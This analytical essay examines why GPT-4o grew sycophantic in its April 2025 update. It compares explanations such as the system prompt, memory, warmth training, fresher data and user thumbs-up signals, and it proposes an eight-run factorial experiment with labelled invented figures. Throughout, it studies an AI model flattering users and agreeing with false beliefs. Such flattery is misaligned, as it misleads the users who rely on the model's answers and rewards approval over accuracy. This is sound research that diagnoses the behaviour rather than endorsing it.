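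The old wording could encourage flattery, since a model that matches an excited user's tone will sound excited about their business plan, but it can't explain by itself why ChatGPT became worse on 25 April. If it had caused the flattery, the trouble should have started when OpenAI added it. Willison passes on reports that it had been in the prompt for much longer, and a leaked copy dated 27 March already contains it. GG, the version before HH, therefore seems to have run with the same instruction for its four weeks as the default.

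If the prompt had caused the problem, replacing the sentence should have solved it. OpenAI says the new prompt was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it began a full rollback the next day. By rolling back, OpenAI gave up HH's gains in science and coding, which it probably would not have done if changing the prompt had been enough.

Any improvement under the new prompt is weak evidence that the old one caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI made two changes at once. It removed the instruction to match the user and added a ban on flattery, which could have reduced the sycophancy whatever its cause. To test whether the old instruction did any harm, OpenAI would have had to remove it without replacing it.

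An experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute gives some idea of how much a system prompt can affect a model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gave three models, including GPT-4o, a system prompt that asked for warmer answers. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points in a large Llama model from Meta and up to 14 points in Qwen-32b, a Chinese model. Training the same models to be warm had larger and more consistent effects.

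The prompt could still have contributed in combination with the new weights. An instruction to match the user's tone might do little harm to a candid model but a lot to one already inclined to please. This is compatible with both Aidan McLaughlin's remark that the system message had "unintended behavior effects" and OpenAI's later statement that the instruction was not the cause.

### Memory

The memory change OpenAI announced on 25 April was modest. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes the release notes, in which OpenAI said it was "optimizing when it saves memories".

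If memory were the main cause, people with long histories should have seen the most flattery and people with new accounts very little. Some flattery should also have continued after the rollback, because replacing the model presumably did not erase what ChatGPT had stored. OpenAI reported no evidence that memory had a broad effect, but it has published no comparison that tests these predictions.

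Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the idea on other models. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a short memory profile. They took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, rewrote them as questions a student might ask, and put them to five models. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

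| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A memory profile more than doubled the rate of sycophancy in Gemini, but the details in the profile may not have caused the increase. Students whose personalities the model had guessed well did not get significantly more agreeable answers than the rest. Jain and colleagues also paired each profile with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suspect that such instructions may influence the model more than the user's history does. When they filled the context with unrelated conversations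 about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini.

GPT-4o served only as the judge in this study, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers also built their own memory profiles, because OpenAI doesn't expose ChatGPT's memory to outside developers. Memory can raise sycophancy a great deal in some models and not at all in others, and GPT-4o could belong to either group.

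Timing is again a problem for the memory explanation. ChatGPT already had memory while GG was the default, so memory alone can't account for the jump. For memory to have caused it, either the April change to memory must have been larger than the release notes suggest, or HH must have used the same memories differently. Memory is a more convincing explanation for why ChatGPT was sycophantic in general, and for why OpenAI's fixed test prompts might have missed the sycophancy, if those prompts didn't include a user's stored details.

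### Training for a better personality

OpenAI said the update was meant to give the model a more intuitive default personality. It did not mention warmth in that aim, though warmth is one obvious way to make a chatbot pleasant to talk to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, intuition was also among the traits that engineers were trying to improve. The notes for the 27 March update, GG, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), likewise describe a model that "feels more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Two successive updates that users found too flattering therefore shared an aim.

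In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training for warmth raises sycophancy when the training doesn't reward user approval. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. They used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning or ratings.

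The warm models' error rates on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user said they were feeling sad. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

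Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which is good evidence that warmth caused the errors. But the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth. If the warm answers contained many lines such as "it makes sense that you feel that way", the models were to some extent being trained to agree. GPT-4o also seems to have lost less accuracy than the other two models in this comparison.

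Of the rival explanations, this one has the best experimental support, including a test on GPT-4o. But OpenAI has not said how it trained HH's personality. If it wrote or selected friendlier example answers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, that training was a separate cause of sycophancy alongside the thumbs signal. If it rewarded answers that users liked, the personality training and the thumbs signal were the same cause.

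OpenAI could separate the effect of warm example answers from that of the thumbs signal by testing copies of HH saved at different stages of training, as Yang and colleagues did with openly published models. The example answers would make the model more sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, while the thumbs signal could affect it only after that.

### Fresher data

OpenAI mentioned fresher data, but little else about it is public. The term could mean recent documents for pre-training, recent example answers, or recent judgements by users and raters. The last two are more plausible causes of the sycophancy, since newer documents about the world would not obviously make a model flatter anyone.

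One possible cause is that the new data contained answers from earlier versions of GPT-4o. If some of the supervised fine-tuning examples came from a version that already flattered users, HH would have learned to imitate them. Later models probably picked up goblin metaphors in a similar way.

The other possible cause is that the conversations had changed. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Recent data would contain more of these conversations, which leave a model more room to agree with the user than factual questions do.

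Both are guesses that no published work has tested. If the data were the main cause, retraining HH on the old data should remove most of the flattery, even with the thumbs signal still in place.

### Sycophancy before April

The behaviour may also have been building up before HH's release. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints that the 27 March update had made ChatGPT too eager to please. eWeek published it on 22 April, three days before OpenAI finished releasing HH. A few of the complaints could have come from people who already had HH in the A/B test, but that test was small, and Crouse describes Reddit threads with thousands of responses or votes.

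The puzzling emails that Altman and other leaders received in March suggest an even earlier start. GG came out on March 27, so unless all the emails arrived in the last five days of the month, some of them concerned an earlier version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a series of updates early in 2025 that increased use of ChatGPT and made it behave more like a friend.

If ChatGPT was already sycophantic before the update, it should have stayed so after OpenAI restored GG. Early checks of this were limited. CNN (2025) asked the restored model whether the reporter was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. The model passed, but one absurd question is a weak test of how it would respond to a business plan. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), posted on 8 May, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities,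 was still asking whether the problem was solved and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

The later comparisons with GPT-5, by OpenAI and by Kirgis and colleagues, are more informative. They tested GG or a close successor, which still scored roughly three times as badly as GPT-5, so a good deal of sycophancy remained after HH.

Users kept complaining too, though their recollections conflict. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed versions after May for agreeing with everything. That is close to the opposite of what happened, which is a reason not to date a change in a model by what users remember. Noshin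 and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so they can't show how common the complaint was.

There is strong evidence that sycophancy came before HH, so if OpenAI first used the thumbs signal in April, the signal probably did not create the behaviour. It could still have amplified it, and the effect would be much more noticeable in a model that already leaned towards flattery. If the signal multiplied the odds of flattery by four, a model that would otherwise flatter in 3% of its answers would do so in 11%, but one that would otherwise flatter in 15% would do so in 41%.

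HH may not have inherited this tendency directly from GG. OpenAI says it had released five major updates since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training. If each update started from the same pre-trained model, the tendency must have carried over through something their post-training shared, such as example answers or reward signals. The shared parts probably included users' choices between pairs of answers. Sycophancy before April is therefore evidence that the thumbs signal was not the origin, but it is not evidence against learning from user approval as the cause.

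### How the explanations compare

| Possible main cause | What one would expect | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Flattery begins with the old wording and ends with it | The wording was in use by 27 March. OpenAI changed it and still rolled the model back |
| Memory | Long-standing users get the most flattery, and some survives the rollback | Memory profiles raised agreement in three of five other models. OpenAI found no broad effect |
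| Personality training | Flattery appears before reinforcement learning | Warmth training alone raised sycophancy, including in GPT-4o. OpenAI's method is unknown |
| Fresher data | Flattery falls when the old data return | None |
| Earlier drift | The previous version also flatters | Complaints before the release, and high scores for GPT-4o after the rollback |
| Thumbs signal | Flattery rises during reinforcement learning and falls without the signal | Employees' accounts of an internal finding, with no published test |

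Earlier drift is the best-established cause, but it explains only where HH started, not the sudden change. The thumbs signal is still the leading candidate for that change because it is the only ingredient that OpenAI's employees reportedly singled out after examining the others. Personality training is the next most likely cause, though it may turn out to be the same thing as the thumbs signal. The system prompt and memory probably made the sycophancy worse for some users without being the main cause. All of these judgements could change if OpenAI published a proper comparison.

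### An experiment with eight training runs

OpenAI could first, without training anything, give HH, GG and an older version, such as the November 2024 snapshot, the same sycophancy test under the same system prompt. This would show how much worse HH was than GG, and how much of the problem was already there.

Finding the cause of the difference requires retraining. In a factorial experiment, OpenAI would train eight variants of HH, with every combination of the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the new data switched on or off, and score them all on the same test. This would give four pairs of models for each ingredient, with the models in each pair differing only in that ingredient. Removing one ingredient at a time from HH would give only one such pair per ingredient.

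The paired test described earlier would work here if a grade for praise were added. OpenAI should score all eight models, without first using an A/B test to narrow them down.

Two of the runs are useful checks on their own. The run with everything on should behave like HH. If it doesn't, chance differences between training runs contributed to the result. The run with everything off should behave like GG. If it still flatters much more than GG, something else in the recipe is the cause, which is possible because OpenAI said its list of changes was incomplete.

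The table gives two sets of invented results, as percentages of answers that are sycophantic. In the first, each ingredient multiplies the odds of sycophancy by a fixed amount, regardless of which other ingredients are present. In the second, the thumbs signal and the memory changes also reinforce each other.

| Ingredients switched on | Separate effects | Thumbs and memory reinforce each other |
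|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Thumbs signal | 10% | 10% |
| Memory | 7% | 7% |
| Data | 6% | 6% |
| Memory and data | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Thumbs signal and data | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Thumbs signal and memory | 13.7% | 32.3% |
| All three | 16.2% | 36.6% |

Six of the eight runs give the same results in both columns. The interaction appears only in the two runs that combine the thumbs signal with memory, so a developer who tested each change alone, as OpenAI says it often does, could not tell a mild problem from a severe one.

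To measure it, convert each percentage to odds (the chance of a sycophantic answer divided by the chance of any other kind) and calculate

interaction = (odds with both × odds with neither) ÷ (odds with thumbs only × odds with memory only)

A result of 1 means that the two changes act separately, and a higher result means that they reinforce each other. The first column gives 1 and the second gives 3. The calculation uses odds because even separate effects don't simply add up in percentage points, so comparing percentages could wrongly suggest reinforcement. In the first column, the thumbs signal adds 5 points and memory adds 2, but the rate with both is 13.7%, not the 12% that simple addition would give.

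At these invented rates, about 160 pairs of questions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 3. An interaction of 1.5 would take about 1,200 pairs, or 19,200 answers across the eight models, which another model could grade. Training is a larger source of uncertainty than the number of questions, because the same recipe can produce somewhat different models each time. OpenAI would need to repeat at least the two extreme runs to measure that variation.

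Some changes to the design would answer further questions:

- To separate dilution from a reward for flattery, OpenAI could add runs in which it shuffles the thumbs scores at random among the answers. The shuffled signal would have the same weight and spread but no preference for flattery. Crossed with memory and data, this makes 12 runs instead of 8.
- To test whether the thumbs signal was simply too strong, OpenAI could add runs with the signal at a quarter and half of its original weight.
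- To include personality training, OpenAI would need 16 runs. It could squeeze four ingredients into 8, but then it couldn't tell the interaction of thumbs and memory from that of data and personality.

Testing the effect of the system prompt would require no extra training. OpenAI could test each of the eight finished models with the old prompt, the old prompt minus the sentence about matching the user, and the new prompt. Comparing the first two would show what the sentence did, and comparing the last two would show how much the ban on flattery helped. OpenAI could test the effect of memory in the same way, using an empty memory store, the profiles of consenting users, and unrelated text of the same length.

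If deleting the sentence reduced sycophancy only in the models trained on the thumbs signal, the prompt and the training caused the problem together. McLaughlin and the employees who blamed user feedback would each have been partly right.
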